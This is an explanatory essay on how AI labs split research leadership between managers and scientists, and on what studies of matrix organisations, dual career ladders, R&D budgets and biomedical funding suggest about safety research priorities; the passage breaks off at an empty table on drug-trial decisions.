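# Split managerial and technical leadership in AI labs and its effect on safety research priorities

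## What is divided when a lab splits its research leadership

Many artificial intelligence companies have split leadership, in which two people divide responsibility for leading a research team. One handles execution management, which covers people, schedules, budgets and delivery. The other, usually a senior scientist, handles scientific direction, which covers choosing research questions and methods and judging the quality of results.

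Ordinary technology firms divide leadership too, mostly for efficiency. In an AI lab, the division also affects safety because safety research uses the same staff and machines as the lab's products. How much of each it gets depends partly on which leader controls them.

### Inside a frontier lab

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A chief executive runs the company and answers to a board or, at Google DeepMind, to the parent company. Research teams train new models and look for better methods. Product teams turn the models into something people will pay for. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards against misuse, while alignment teams try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some labs also have a top scientific post alongside the chief executive. In *Measuring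 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) signs as Anthropic's Chief Science Officer and refers to Jakub Pachocki as OpenAI's Chief Scientist.

These teams' work overlaps. OpenAI's job advert *Technical Lead, Safety Research* describes a role that includes both setting research directions and launching safety improvements in the company's products. Anthropic has advertised for an alignment researcher who can drive ambitious research agendas "while also shipping practical improvements to production systems". A single researcher can therefore face product pressure, in which demands to release or improve products compete with safety research for people, compute and time.

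Compute, the computing capacity needed to train and study models, is the scarcest resource a safety team must get from others. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab in which capability research, safety research and paying customers compete for the same chips, and cites a company filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The model starts from an assumed split of 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. Real figures are rare. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate, for one week, that safety work used 6 percent of research and development compute. Gan's 5 percent of all compute is about 9 percent on that measure. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost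 $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Safety researchers also need access to the models. Anthropic (2026) has restated its long-held view that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. If that is right, an alignment team that loses an argument about access can't simply switch to a smaller model. The team also needs colleagues who know how to run large experiments, and the rest of the company wants them too.

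### Two jobs and five powers

Kuhn's *Categories of leadership on technical teams*, adapted from an internal document written for Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of how a lab divides these jobs. Kuhn divides team leadership into overall direction, people management, project management and technical leadership, and argues that one person seldom does all four well. People and project management make up most of execution management. Technical leadership, the responsibility for the quality of the technical work, is part of scientific direction.

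Either managers or technical leads can set overall direction, meaning the choice of goals and priorities. On Anthropic's inference team, which runs the models for users, managers set priorities and senior engineers lead the technical work. On the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, the scientist Chris Olah was responsible for both overall direction and technical leadership, while Shan Carter managed people and projects. According to Kuhn, this was because the team's priorities depended on difficult technical judgements, such as its heavy bet on the superposition hypothesis (roughly, that a neural network represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts overlap). A manager without a deep feel for the science would have been guessing. The division changed somewhat once the team grew to include sub-teams.

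Anthropic's recruitment followed the same pattern. *Team Manager, Interpretability* says the manager will not be primarily responsible for research direction, because leading research, engineering, projects and people is too much for one person on a larger team. A later advert, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, gives the manager some responsibility for direction, alongside the research lead. *Team Manager, Alignment Finetuning* pairs a manager with a research lead on a team that trains models to have better values and be more honest. Other safety teams have a single leader. For biological safety research, Anthropic advertised for one manager to set the technical direction, decide where the team invests and take responsibility for the results.

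Job titles settle less than they seem to. A "research lead" may or may not be able to keep a researcher on a project when someone else wants that researcher. Five powers give a better description of any arrangement:

- **Choosing questions:** deciding what the team studies and by what methods.
- **Allocating people and compute:** deciding who works on what, and which experiments get machine time.
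- **Setting pay and promotion:** writing the reviews on which a researcher's career depends. This power shapes what people volunteer for, even when nobody mentions it.
- **Stopping work or a release:** cancelling a study, or holding back a model. A leader may be able to do one and not the other.
- **Answering for the outcome:** having to explain a failure, and bearing the consequences.

The leader in charge of scientific direction chooses the research questions, while the leader who manages execution usually decides staffing, pay and promotion. These definitions leave open who may stop a release and who is accountable when one goes wrong. Someone above both leaders often controls compute, and none of the three job adverts for managers paired with research leads mentions control over it.

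### Four arrangements

A lab can pair a managerial head with a scientific head, as Anthropic did for interpretability. It can also appoint scientific co-leads, two or more researchers who head a team jointly, whether or not they divide the duties. Another option is to put one executive over both research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this in July 2026, when it merged the two under a new vice-president. Finally, a lab can create a technical authority, as NASA has, which is a person or office outside the project's chain of command that can refuse approval on technical or safety grounds.

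The table shows each arrangement on its own, but labs combine them. A technical authority is always added to some other way of running the teams.

| Power | Managerial and scientific heads | Scientific co-leads | One head over research and safety | Technical authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Scientific head | Co-leads together | The single head, or a deputy | Stays with the research teams |
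| Allocating people and compute | Managerial head for people; executives for compute | Co-leads within the team's allotment; executives beyond it | The single head | Stays with the project line |
| Setting pay and promotion | Managerial head | Co-leads, or a manager above them | The single head | Project line for its staff; the authority for its own |
| Stopping work or a release | Either head can stall a study; executives hold back a release | Co-leads can end a study; executives hold back a release | The single head, under the chief executive | The authority can refuse a release |
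| Answering for the outcome | Each head for a part | Co-leads jointly | The single head | Project line for delivery; the authority for its approval |

A hypothetical case shows why these differences matter. An alignment team of ten wants six weeks on a large block of compute to study whether a model that behaves well in training still does so when it has reason to believe that nobody is checking. The study will not help any product this year. The company plans to launch a new model in the same six weeks, and it needs eight of the ten researchers for the launch because they know how to test for dangerous behaviour. Testing is also safety work, so nobody in the dispute opposes safety, but only the launch has a set date.

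When a lab has a managerial head and a scientific head, the request for staff goes to the manager. The research lead may be right that the study matters more and still have nobody left to run it. The manager hasn't cancelled anything, only moved eight people. Those people have reason to go along because the manager writes their reviews. Engineers in a matrix organisation, who report to both a project manager and a functional manager, can face similar pressure. The lead can appeal to the executive above both heads, but that executive may well be responsible for the launch date. Whether the lead can overrule the manager depends heavily on who reports to whom. Kuhn compares the interpretability split to companies where a chief technology officer sets direction and the vice-president who runs the engineers reports to that officer. In a lab organised that way, the scientist can overrule the manager,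 but a scientist who reports to the manager can only try to persuade. The manager is accountable if the launch tests slip. It is harder to say who is accountable if the study never happens, because the lead did not give the staff away and the manager never promised a result.

Two scientific co-leads may have more influence in the argument, provided they agree. An executive will find it harder to dismiss two respected researchers than one, and the team keeps a scientific voice if either leaves. The co-leads can choose the study and assign their own people to it, but the executive who controls the machines decides whether they get six weeks of compute beyond the team's allotment. They can appeal that decision to the chief executive. If one co-lead thinks the launch tests are more urgent than the study, the team has no position until someone above them imposes one. Both are responsible for the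 result, and unless they have written down who does what, each can fairly blame the other.

A single head over research and safety could settle the matter quickly. Unlike a team leader, this executive can take machine time and testers from capability research and leave the alignment study alone. It is also clear afterwards who was responsible for the decision. However, the alignment team can appeal only to the person who has just ruled against it, or over that person's head to the chief executive or the board. No senior colleague has the sole job of arguing for safety, and if the same executive has promised the launch, the trade-off may never come up in a meeting where anyone could object to it.

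A technical authority does not change who makes the staffing decision. Its power begins when the launch team asks for approval. If the eight researchers have stayed on the study and the tests are incomplete, the authority can refuse, and the launch must wait or find testers elsewhere. The head of the launch can appeal to the chief executive, who can approve the launch only by openly overruling a safety objection. Responsibility is fairly clear, since the project answers for delivery and the authority answers for what it approved. But this arrangement could make things worse for the long-term study, because a strict authority increases the demand for testing and the testers are on the alignment team. The authority would protect the study only if its remit covered research as well as releases, or if the company had to keep a separate testing staff.

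### What evidence exists

No published study appears to have compared what happens to safety research in AI teams with and without split leadership. Among the closest works, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviews the companies' safety literature and their incentives to work on particular topics, but does not consider who leads the teams. *Leading Through the Singularity*, a management article, describes the influence of people management on safety culture in these companies as underexplored. Gan's model has a single planner dividing a lab's compute, so it cannot represent a disagreement between a manager and a scientist.

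Company documents, such as Kuhn's essay and the job adverts, are good evidence of how a lab means to divide the work, but they can't show who prevails when leaders disagree over staff. Journalists' accounts come closer to showing this, but they date quickly and companies contest them. Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025) noted in *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated in November 2025, that the co-founder Greg Brockman was not immediately at the top and spent most of his time writing code. In 2026 The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* described a string of reorganisations that all seemed to consolidate power under him. Sometimes even the basic facts are disputed. Constantin (2026) relates in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded a team that assessed catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI says the team remains.

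Numbers on safety effort measure a result but not its cause. Anthropic tracks how it divides its compute partly because it considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But a change in the share that goes to safety could come from a new leader, a launch or problems at the data centre. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a marked fall in the safety share of Anthropic's published output, but acknowledges that the capabilities side of the company may simply be publishing more.

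Outside evaluators are sometimes given access to a lab's internal data and staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks and interviewed the company's employees. METR was studying the speed of development, and even on that subject the public saw only part of the basis for its findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could ask who decides when a launch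 and a long-term study need the same staff.

Researchers and investigators have examined industrial laboratories, large scientific collaborations and NASA far more closely than AI labs, so the case for or against split leadership in AI labs has to rely on analogy for now. The work differs, though, because an engineering project usually has a specification to meet, while alignment researchers often cannot say beforehand what a good result would look like. The evidence from AI labs themselves is a handful of cases, several of them at OpenAI, pieced together from company statements and press reports.

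## Engineers with two managers: the Katz and Allen study

By the 1970s, many aerospace and electronics companies had adopted the matrix organisation, which gave their engineers two managers. The project manager was responsible for delivering a result on time and within budget, and the functional manager headed a technical discipline and was responsible for the quality of the technical work. Almost nobody had checked whether the arrangement worked, and R&D managers often described it to Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen of MIT's Sloan School of Management as a necessary evil.

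Katz and Allen (1981), in *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, described the matrix as a way of setting two pressures against each other. Project managers want to ship the product, while functional managers want technical excellence and up-to-date technology. If functional managers win every argument, the product tends to rely on unproven technology and to be late, since engineers can always make it a little better. If project managers win, quality suffers to meet the schedule, and over the years the firm can lose the technical ability its later products will need. Alignment researchers have a similar fear about product pressure. Katz and Allen expected projects to do best when the two managers had equal influence.

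### How Katz and Allen measured influence and performance

Katz and Allen gave questionnaires to engineers and scientists in ten organisations: two government laboratories, three non-profit firms funded mostly by government agencies, two aerospace companies, two electronics companies and one consumer goods company. More than 2,000 people in 201 project teams replied, and the response rate was at least 82 percent in every organisation. About half of the teams had no matrix structure. Katz and Allen kept the 104 teams in which at least a quarter of the members reported formally to two managers, neither of whom reported to the other.

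If an AI lab's research lead reports to the team's people manager, or the manager reports to the lead, the two do not form a matrix in this sense, and the results apply only loosely.

Engineers rated their two managers' relative influence on a scale from 1 (the project manager dominated) to 7 (the functional manager dominated), with 4 meaning that neither did. They gave ratings for four areas: the details of their project work, their pay and advancement, their selection for the project, and the overall conduct of the organisation. Katz and Allen averaged the answers within each team and classed averages below 3.5 as project-dominated, those above 4.5 as functional-dominated, and those in between as balanced. A team of five that answered 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 would average 3.4 and count as project-dominated, but changing one 3 to a 4 would raise the average to 3.6 and make the team balanced. Katz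 and Allen tried other widths for the middle band and found that the results changed little.

The scale measures only the managers' relative influence, so a team with two powerful managers and a team with two powerless ones could both score 4, although working in them would be quite different.

Katz and Allen measured performance by asking managers at least one level above both the project manager and the functional manager to rate the teams. These managers said on a five-point scale whether each team was performing above, below or at the level they expected. They rated only projects they knew, independently and in confidence, and each project received four or five ratings on average. The raters agreed well, with reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). Katz and Allen relied on opinion because no objective measure allowed a fair comparison between, say, a radar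 project and a consumer product.

### Which teams did best

The table gives the results of the 1981 paper. The usual arrangement was seldom the one with the best ratings.

| Area of influence | Who usually had more | Which teams had the highest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Technical details of the work | Project manager, in more than half of teams | Balanced teams, but the difference was not quite statistically significant |
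| Pay and promotion | Functional manager, in almost 80 percent of teams | Balanced teams |
| Selection of staff | Functional manager, by a smaller margin | No relation to ratings |
| The three areas above, combined | Functional manager in 44 percent, balanced in almost 36 percent, project manager in 20 percent | Balanced teams |
| Influence in the wider organisation | Split almost evenly, with only 13 percent balanced | Teams whose project manager dominated |

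The contrast is clearest in decisions about pay. Functional managers dominated these decisions in nearly four out of five teams, and those teams had the lowest average rating of the three groups.

The ratings did not depend on who chose the staff. This result is more surprising, because Katz and Allen had a good argument for balance in staffing too. Project managers know what a project needs, and functional managers know what their people can do. A project manager with a free hand would also take talent from less favoured projects, which Katz and Allen said had happened at some aerospace firms that did well on their top projects and then ran into deep trouble as companies. The question concerned an engineer's original selection for the project, so the answers provide little evidence about a manager who pulls people off a study halfway through.

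The results for influence in the wider organisation contradicted the hypothesis. Teams did best when the project manager clearly had more influence, less well when the functional manager did, and worst when the two were equal. Katz and Allen suggested that engineers need a clear connection to power somewhere in the organisation, and that a project manager with good standing gives them enough stability to cope with disagreements inside the team. Engineers also rated the more influential manager as better connected inside and outside the organisation, and better at obtaining resources and settling conflicts with other groups.

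Project managers may have become influential because their projects went well, rather than the other way round. Katz and Allen tested this by looking separately at project managers who had been with their project for less than two years, which they thought was too short a time to build a reputation on it. These teams' average rating was 3.56 when the project manager had more organisational influence, 3.22 when the functional manager had more, and 3.07 when influence was balanced. Teams with longer-serving project managers scored a little higher in every group, and the groups ranked in the same order.

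This makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A manager can arrive with a reputation from an earlier project, and companies may give their most promising projects to people who already have influence. The senior managers who gave the ratings may also have thought well of the project managers they had promoted. The gap between 3.56 and 3.07 is about half a point on a five-point scale, and judging by the reported statistics, only about 66 teams were divided among the six groups.

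The findings also varied by sector. Projects with balanced influence over technical details were rated higher in industry and government, but the balance made no difference in the non-profit firms. Projects with balanced influence over pay were rated highest in industry and the non-profit firms, while government projects were rated higher when the project manager controlled pay. The project manager had the greater organisational influence in every government project, so the result on organisational influence comes only from the other two sectors.

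### What changed in the published article

Katz and Allen revised the paper in 1983 under the same title and published it in 1985 in the *Academy of Management Journal*. The article covers 86 teams in nine organisations. It keeps two of the 1981 paper's main findings, that influence over pay and promotion is best balanced between the two managers and that the project manager should have more influence in the wider organisation. The 1981 paper also favoured balance on technical details, but the article reports the highest performance when the functional manager has more influence over the technical work and the project manager has more influence outside the team.

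The result probably changed largely because the original was weak. In 1981 the advantage of balanced influence over technical details was not statistically significant, and for any one question Katz and Allen had complete data on only 66 to 92 of their 104 teams. Removing one organisation and 18 teams could easily reverse a difference that small. The 1981 paper also merged technical details, pay and staffing into a single score when it looked at internal and organisational influence together. That score would hide the article's best-performing combination, in which the functional manager leads on either technical details or pay and shares influence over the other.

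The article's version makes sense as a division of labour, since functional managers usually know the technology better and project managers are better placed to win resources. It is also more favourable to a scientific lead. But the finding changed so much between drafts that it is weak evidence. The results on pay and organisational influence are safer to use because they appear in both drafts.

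### The paper matrix

Katz and Allen's explanation for the result on pay may be the most useful part of the study for AI labs. A company can show two managers as equals on its organisation chart and carefully define their duties, but its engineers may still conclude that only one has real authority. Katz and Allen call this a "paper matrix". The manager with real authority is usually the one who appears to control raises and promotions. When the two managers want different things, engineers do what that manager wants, and the other has little influence.

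Engineers' views of who controls their pay depend more on what they see than on how the decision was made. If two managers agree on a raise but only the department head announces it to the engineer, the engineer will credit the department head. Katz and Allen thought this partly explained why engineers saw functional managers as having almost total control over pay, even where project managers had been consulted in detail.

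Other research on project managers supports the idea. *Project managers are gaining power within matrix organizations* describes a 1974 poll in which Thamhain and Gemmill asked members of project teams why they usually complied with a project manager's requests. Most put formal authority first, though project managers in a matrix have almost none. In a large electronics firm, top management gave higher ratings to project managers whose staff reported more support for their requests, according to *The effectiveness of different power styles of project managers in gaining project support*.

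### An alignment team with two heads

In most of the matrix teams Katz and Allen studied, both managers had influence over the engineer: the functional manager, responsible for technical quality, had the most say over pay, and the project manager, responsible for delivery, had the most say over daily work. Suppose an alignment team divides its leadership between a research lead and a people manager, who controls pay and answers for the schedule. The research lead is responsible for technical quality, like the functional manager, but can influence the team only through scientific arguments. The team is therefore at greater risk than a typical engineering team in the study of having a matrix that exists only on paper.

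A fairly easy remedy follows from the study. The two heads could write reviews together, and both could be present when a researcher hears about a raise or promotion. If the lead's opinion already counts for half of the decision but researchers don't know it, the lab has the drawbacks of shared control without the benefit.

Katz and Allen found that teams did worst when neither manager had more influence in the wider organisation, so a lab that gives its two heads the same rank and expects them to share the job of dealing with executives may be choosing the weakest option. The findings suggest making one of them responsible for requesting compute and settling disputes with other teams, but don't clearly show which one. Both project managers and functional managers in the study were better at this kind of work when they had influence. A well-known scientist may get a faster hearing from a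 chief executive than a people manager would, and in that case it makes sense for the scientist to ask.

The matrix fits more closely when an alignment team lends people to a launch. The head of the launch is then a project manager, with a date to meet, and the head of the alignment team is a functional manager, with a discipline to maintain. Applied here, the result on organisational influence implies, uncomfortably for safety, that the work goes best when the head of the launch has more influence in the company than the head of alignment.

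Allen (1986), in *Organizational Structure, Information Technology and R&D Productivity*, offers a rule that bears on whether six weeks of launch testing harms the researchers themselves. Engineers learn about developments in their field mainly by talking to colleagues in the same specialty, so they should stay in their own department if their field changes quickly and their assignment is long. They should join the project team if the field is stable or the assignment is short. The case for a single project team is stronger when the parts of the project depend more on one another. Allen observed that companies usually did the opposite, leaving people in their departments for short projects and forming separate teams for long ones.

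Alignment research changes fast, so under this rule a researcher who joins a product team for two years should stay in the alignment department and work with the product team through a matrix. A researcher lent for six weeks can move to the product team completely. However, the rule is meant to keep specialists up to date and does not account for the alignment research that stops while they are away. Allen also derived it by reasoning about communication and did not test it on a set of projects.

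### What the performance ratings could miss

Katz and Allen's conclusions about performance all depend on senior managers' opinions of each project. Those opinions are a reasonable measure for an engineering project with a customer and a specification, but they could be a biased one for alignment research.

If the study of how a model behaves when it believes nobody is checking finds a serious problem, the launch slips, and an executive asked about the launch team will probably say that it performed below expectations. If the head of the launch has enough influence to move the researchers to other work, the study never runs, the model ships on time and the launch team scores well. The harm may not appear until much later, and people may never trace it back to the missing study. A survey in the style of Katz and Allen would then record the second case as the better-managed project.

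The alignment team's own rating could mislead too. The raters compared each team with what they expected of it, so executives who expect little from safety research might give a modest result a high score. A team that correctly reports that its method failed might get a low score.

Katz and Allen warned that an overly dominant project side could damage a firm's long-term technical capability. But their ratings each covered one project at a single point in time, so Katz and Allen could not show whether teams with powerful project managers were causing such damage.

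Other evidence shows that results depend heavily on which measure is used. *The Suitability of Matrix Management for Development Projects* cites a study by Marquis of 38 firms doing research and development for the government. Projects run by functional departments had higher technical ratings but usually ran over budget and behind schedule. Projects run by project teams did better on cost and schedule but slightly worse on technical success. A single overall rating would have combined these effects, so the result would have depended on how much the raters cared about deadlines. The technical measure is probably more relevant to safety, although Marquis defined technical success as a product that worked.

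Applying Katz and Allen's method to an AI lab would require a measure that counts studies that never took place, a follow-up some years later, and raters who do not benefit from a model's launch, such as outside alignment specialists. Until someone does this, their study is better evidence about whom researchers will obey than about which arrangement produces safer models.

A later study, *Matrix management effectiveness*, reports a survey of programme managers and engineers at nine military and aerospace contractors, which found the matrix structure effective and the programme manager's role critical to its success. This agrees with Katz and Allen on the importance of the project side, though some of the respondents were themselves programme managers. GlobalSpec's *The Engineering Firm's Dilemma* summarises a 2015 article by Floortje Blindenbach-Driessen on 142 projects in 95 firms. Multidisciplinary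 teams helped in firms organised by function and in firms that kept innovation in a separate department, but not where the disciplines failed to recognise one another's expertise. If the same holds for AI labs, joint work between alignment researchers and product engineers would help most where the two groups usually work separately, provided the engineers respect the alignment researchers' expertise.

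### The dual ladder

Many companies that used the matrix to divide authority over a piece of work also divided careers, with a managerial ladder for people who ran teams and a technical ladder for scientists and engineers who wanted to keep doing research. This dual ladder, in use since before 1950, promised equal pay and status at equivalent levels, so that a good scientist would not have to become a poor manager to get a raise. The dual ladder matters to split leadership because a lab that wants a scientific head without managerial duties needs some way to promote that person.

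In *The dual ladder*, Allen and Katz (1985) doubted that the dual ladder worked as intended. They asked engineers and scientists how much they would like to move up the managerial ladder, move up the technical ladder, or work on challenging projects regardless of promotion. *Dual Ladder Delusion* (Delay, 2006) gives the results as 32.6 percent for management, 21.6 percent for the technical ladder and 45.8 percent for interesting projects. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give almost the same split, at 32, 20 and 48 percent.

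Accounts of the sample differ more. Allen and Katz's abstract reports nearly 1,500 people in nine organisations, Delay reports 2,157 people, and the slides refer to ten organisations. In each account, the ladder built for technical staff was the least popular of the three choices.

The preference for interesting projects was also stronger among older staff. In a follow-up, *The treble ladder revisited*, Allen and Katz (1991) acknowledged that a survey taken at one time could not show whether people change as they age or whether the older generation had always been different.

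If nearly half of researchers care more about interesting work than about promotion, as the survey suggests, the manager who controls pay may have less influence over them than Katz and Allen supposed. A research lead who can offer a good problem and the compute to work on it also has something to bargain with. However, the survey asked about careers in general, and saying on a questionnaire that promotion doesn't matter is easier than disappointing the person who decides it.

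Katz, Tushman and Allen (1990) noted in *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders* that managers tend to gain staff and influence with each promotion, while people on the technical ladder gain freedom to pursue their own interests, often at the expense of influence. Companies also misused the technical ladder to console people they had passed over for management, or as a place to put managers who had failed. A scientific head with a technical-ladder post may be free to choose research questions but unable to get anyone assigned to them.

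Katz and colleagues studied how people moved up the two ladders at one large laboratory with 345 technical employees and 61 projects. They recorded who talked to whom on one random day a week for 15 weeks, then checked five years later who had been promoted. About 37 percent of the original group had left. Those who stayed tended to rise on the same ladder as their supervisors. Of the engineers whose supervisor had risen on the technical ladder, 41.7 percent did too, compared with fewer than 10 percent of everyone else.

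Of the engineers who had worked for a "gatekeeper", a supervisor with unusually wide contacts inside and outside the laboratory, 41.2 percent became managers, compared with 15.2 percent of those with other supervisors. In product development, engineers under gatekeepers also spoke to their department manager about four times as often. All but one of the gatekeepers went into management themselves, so the best-connected people joined the managers, who already held the power.

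The same could happen to an alignment team led by a scientist on the technical ladder. Its junior researchers would learn to do good research but would seldom meet the executives who decide on launches, and some years later few of the executives making those decisions would have come from the team. The age groups that Katz and colleagues compared included only 18 technical promotions and 14 managerial ones, and the researchers cautioned that their results might be specific to that laboratory.

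Contact with other parts of the company may help a scientific head who is isolated. Among the 18 people promoted on the technical ladder, those who had talked more with departments such as marketing, manufacturing and finance tended to have higher performance ratings five years later, with a correlation of 0.66. The contact may have made their work more useful or given it sponsors elsewhere in the company. But the ratings again came from senior managers, who may have thought better of the people they heard about most. For a research lead in an AI lab, the equivalent would be regular contact with the teams that train and sell models.

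## Who controls the research budget: corporate laboratories and science funders

Katz and Allen studied who influenced engineers after a company had decided to fund their project. Whoever makes that funding decision has more say over what gets studied, and can often end the work by not renewing the money. Four studies of corporate laboratories, academic biologists and drug companies show how this control affects the risks researchers take. Some of the studies separate cause from coincidence much better than others.

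### Central and divisional budgets

A large company can fund research from a central budget or let each product division fund its own. Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, asked whether the two arrangements produce different kinds of invention. They expected research that serves several divisions to be hard to organise when each division has its own money, because the divisions have to coordinate before starting. A central laboratory avoids most of that bargaining, so they expected its inventions to influence more of the technology that comes later and to draw on a wider range of fields.

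The evidence broadly supported this. Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022), one of whom also worked on the original study, write that centralised firms in that study searched more broadly and had broader impact. They also cite work by Arora, Belenzon and Rios in which such firms produced more patents per research dollar.

The same problem arises with alignment research. A reliable test for deception would be useful to every product team in an AI lab, but no single team would gain enough to pay for all of it. A division head who paid for it anyway would be judged on the division's own results, probably within the year, and would lose little by stopping. *Managerial Incentives and Investment in R&D in Large Multiproduct Firms* found that firms that rewarded divisions for annual financial performance spent less on R&D relative to their size, even after adjustment for industry, diversification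 and size. Long-term rewards may have softened the effect, but they did not make managers take more risks. The study recommends that executives judge division managers by understanding their strategies instead of by annual returns, though this gets harder as a company diversifies.

None of this proves that central budgets cause broader research. A company whose science already cuts across its products has good reason to centralise, and would probably produce broad inventions either way. In a draft of a later study, Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) acknowledged that earlier work, including Argyres and Silverman's own, had shown only "static, cross-sectional associations". That work had compared different firms without tracking what changed when a firm reorganised.

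The published version, *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation* (2020), looked at changes in structure. When companies centralised authority over the research budget, their inventors became better connected with one another and their innovations became broader. Moving authority back to the divisions did not have the opposite effect, perhaps because people kept the contacts they had made. Studying such changes gives better evidence than comparing firms, but whatever prompted a company to reorganise, such as a new chief executive or a failing product, could also have altered its research.

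### Paying research heads for long-term results

From the late 1980s, American companies cut back their central laboratories and tied the pay of senior research staff to corporate performance. Many scientists disliked this. In 1992 the National Science Board, which advises the US government on science, complained that companies were putting current customers ahead of longer-term goals.

Lerner and Wulf (2007), in *Innovation and Incentives*, tested the complaint with confidential data on how companies paid their heads of research. Among firms with centralised R&D, those that gave their research heads more long-term incentives, such as stock options and restricted stock, had more heavily cited patents. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Incentives to R&D Directors Improve Corporate R&D Performance*, these firms also won awards more often and produced more original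 patents. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, note that the study found no relationship between short-term incentives and innovation.

The condition about centralised firms matters most for split leadership. In those firms, the head of research had authority over R&D decisions across the company, and so could end a weak project or continue a slow one. Options pay out over years, so the head gained from continuing a project only if it eventually made the company worth more. If an AI lab gave the same options to a chief scientist with no authority over budgets, the chief scientist couldn't act on the incentive.

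The association Lerner and Wulf found could easily have other explanations. A company with good prospects may grant options more freely, and a research head who expects a breakthrough has more reason to accept them. Patent citations are also a poor measure of success in safety research. Inventors cite the patents they build on, but a study that leads a lab to hold back a dangerous model may leave nothing to cite. Stock options also reward whatever raises the share price, which in an AI company could easily be an early launch.

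### Tolerating early failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH awarded the grant and strongly advised him to drop the third. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, had good evidence that it was working within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting technique in 2007. He has said that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong results in time.

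Azoulay and colleagues use this story to introduce a comparison of two ways of funding biology. The NIH mostly funds projects with agreed deliverables, for about three to five years, and is not very forgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, funds people, usually for five years, and lets them move money and effort to a new idea when an old one fails. If it drops a scientist, it keeps paying for two years so that the laboratory does not have to close.

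HHMI ends some appointments, but it is more lenient at the first review. About 15 percent of investigators lost their position at that review, and about 28 percent of those who remained lost theirs at the second. Scientists' achievements in the preceding term clearly affected their chances only at the second review. At each review, they submitted just five papers and defended their work before a panel of eminent scientists from outside HHMI, so a long list of minor results did not help.

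Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on other funders, especially the NIH. They removed scientists who had no reasonable counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

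On the preferred estimates, HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39 percent, the number among the most cited 5 percent in their field by 55 percent, and the number among the most cited 1 percent by 97 percent. HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than their least cited paper from before their appointment, adjusting for the papers' age. Their topics shifted more, and NIH reviewers gave their grant applications worse scores. These results are consistent with HHMI scientists taking bigger risks.

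The two groups performed about equally well for the first three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who compared them after two years would have seen no reason to choose the more generous scheme. AI research moves faster than biology, so a lab might not have to wait as long, but an alignment team that must justify itself at every model launch is in much the same position as a biologist whose grant runs out before the experiment works.

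Of the four studies, this one comes closest to showing cause and effect, because it tracks the same people before and after their funding changed and compares them with scientists whose careers had been similar. But HHMI did not choose its investigators at random. Its judges may have recognised people who were about to try something new and would have done so on any grant. HHMI scientists also had bigger budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than those on NIH money. The effects of the long terms, the freedom to change direction and the detailed feedback cannot be separated, because all three came together. Azoulay and colleagues also caution that the effect might shrink if a funder extended the scheme to everyone, since HHMI picks only scientists of exceptional promise.

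### Who stops a failing project

Patience can also keep bad research going. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drug candidates that publicly listed companies took into clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Trials have three phases. Phase I is small and mainly tests safety, Phase II also tests whether the drug works, and Phase III may involve thousands of patients and costs far more. After each phase, someone must decide whether to continue.

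In a large drug company, senior managers make that choice across many candidates and have little reason to favour any one of them. In a young company with one or two candidates, the people deciding may lose their jobs, or the value of years of specialised knowledge, if the drug dies. Guedj and Scharfstein express the difference with a simple rule. A company should pay for a Phase II trial if

*p* × *X* − *I* ≥ *A*

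where *p* is the chance that the trial succeeds, *X* is what success would be worth, *I* is the cost of the trial and *A* is what the company could get by selling the compound now. A manager who benefits personally from continuing adds that benefit, *b*, to the left-hand side.

Suppose a drug trial costs $20 million, success would be worth $100 million, and the compound could be sold for $5 million instead. The trial is worth running for shareholders if its chance of success is at least 25 percent. If continuing is worth another $10 million to the manager, the manager will go ahead at 15 percent. Drugs with a chance of success between 15 and 25 percent will therefore be tested even though shareholders would be better off selling them.

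If this is right, early-stage companies should start more Phase II trials and get worse results from them. The effect should be weaker in companies short of cash, because outside investors would refuse to fund the worst trials. The figures below fit both predictions. Guedj and Scharfstein counted a company as early-stage if its revenues were no more than $30 million, and as short of cash if it held less than $30 million.

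| | Mature firms | Early-stage firms short of cash | Early-stage firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
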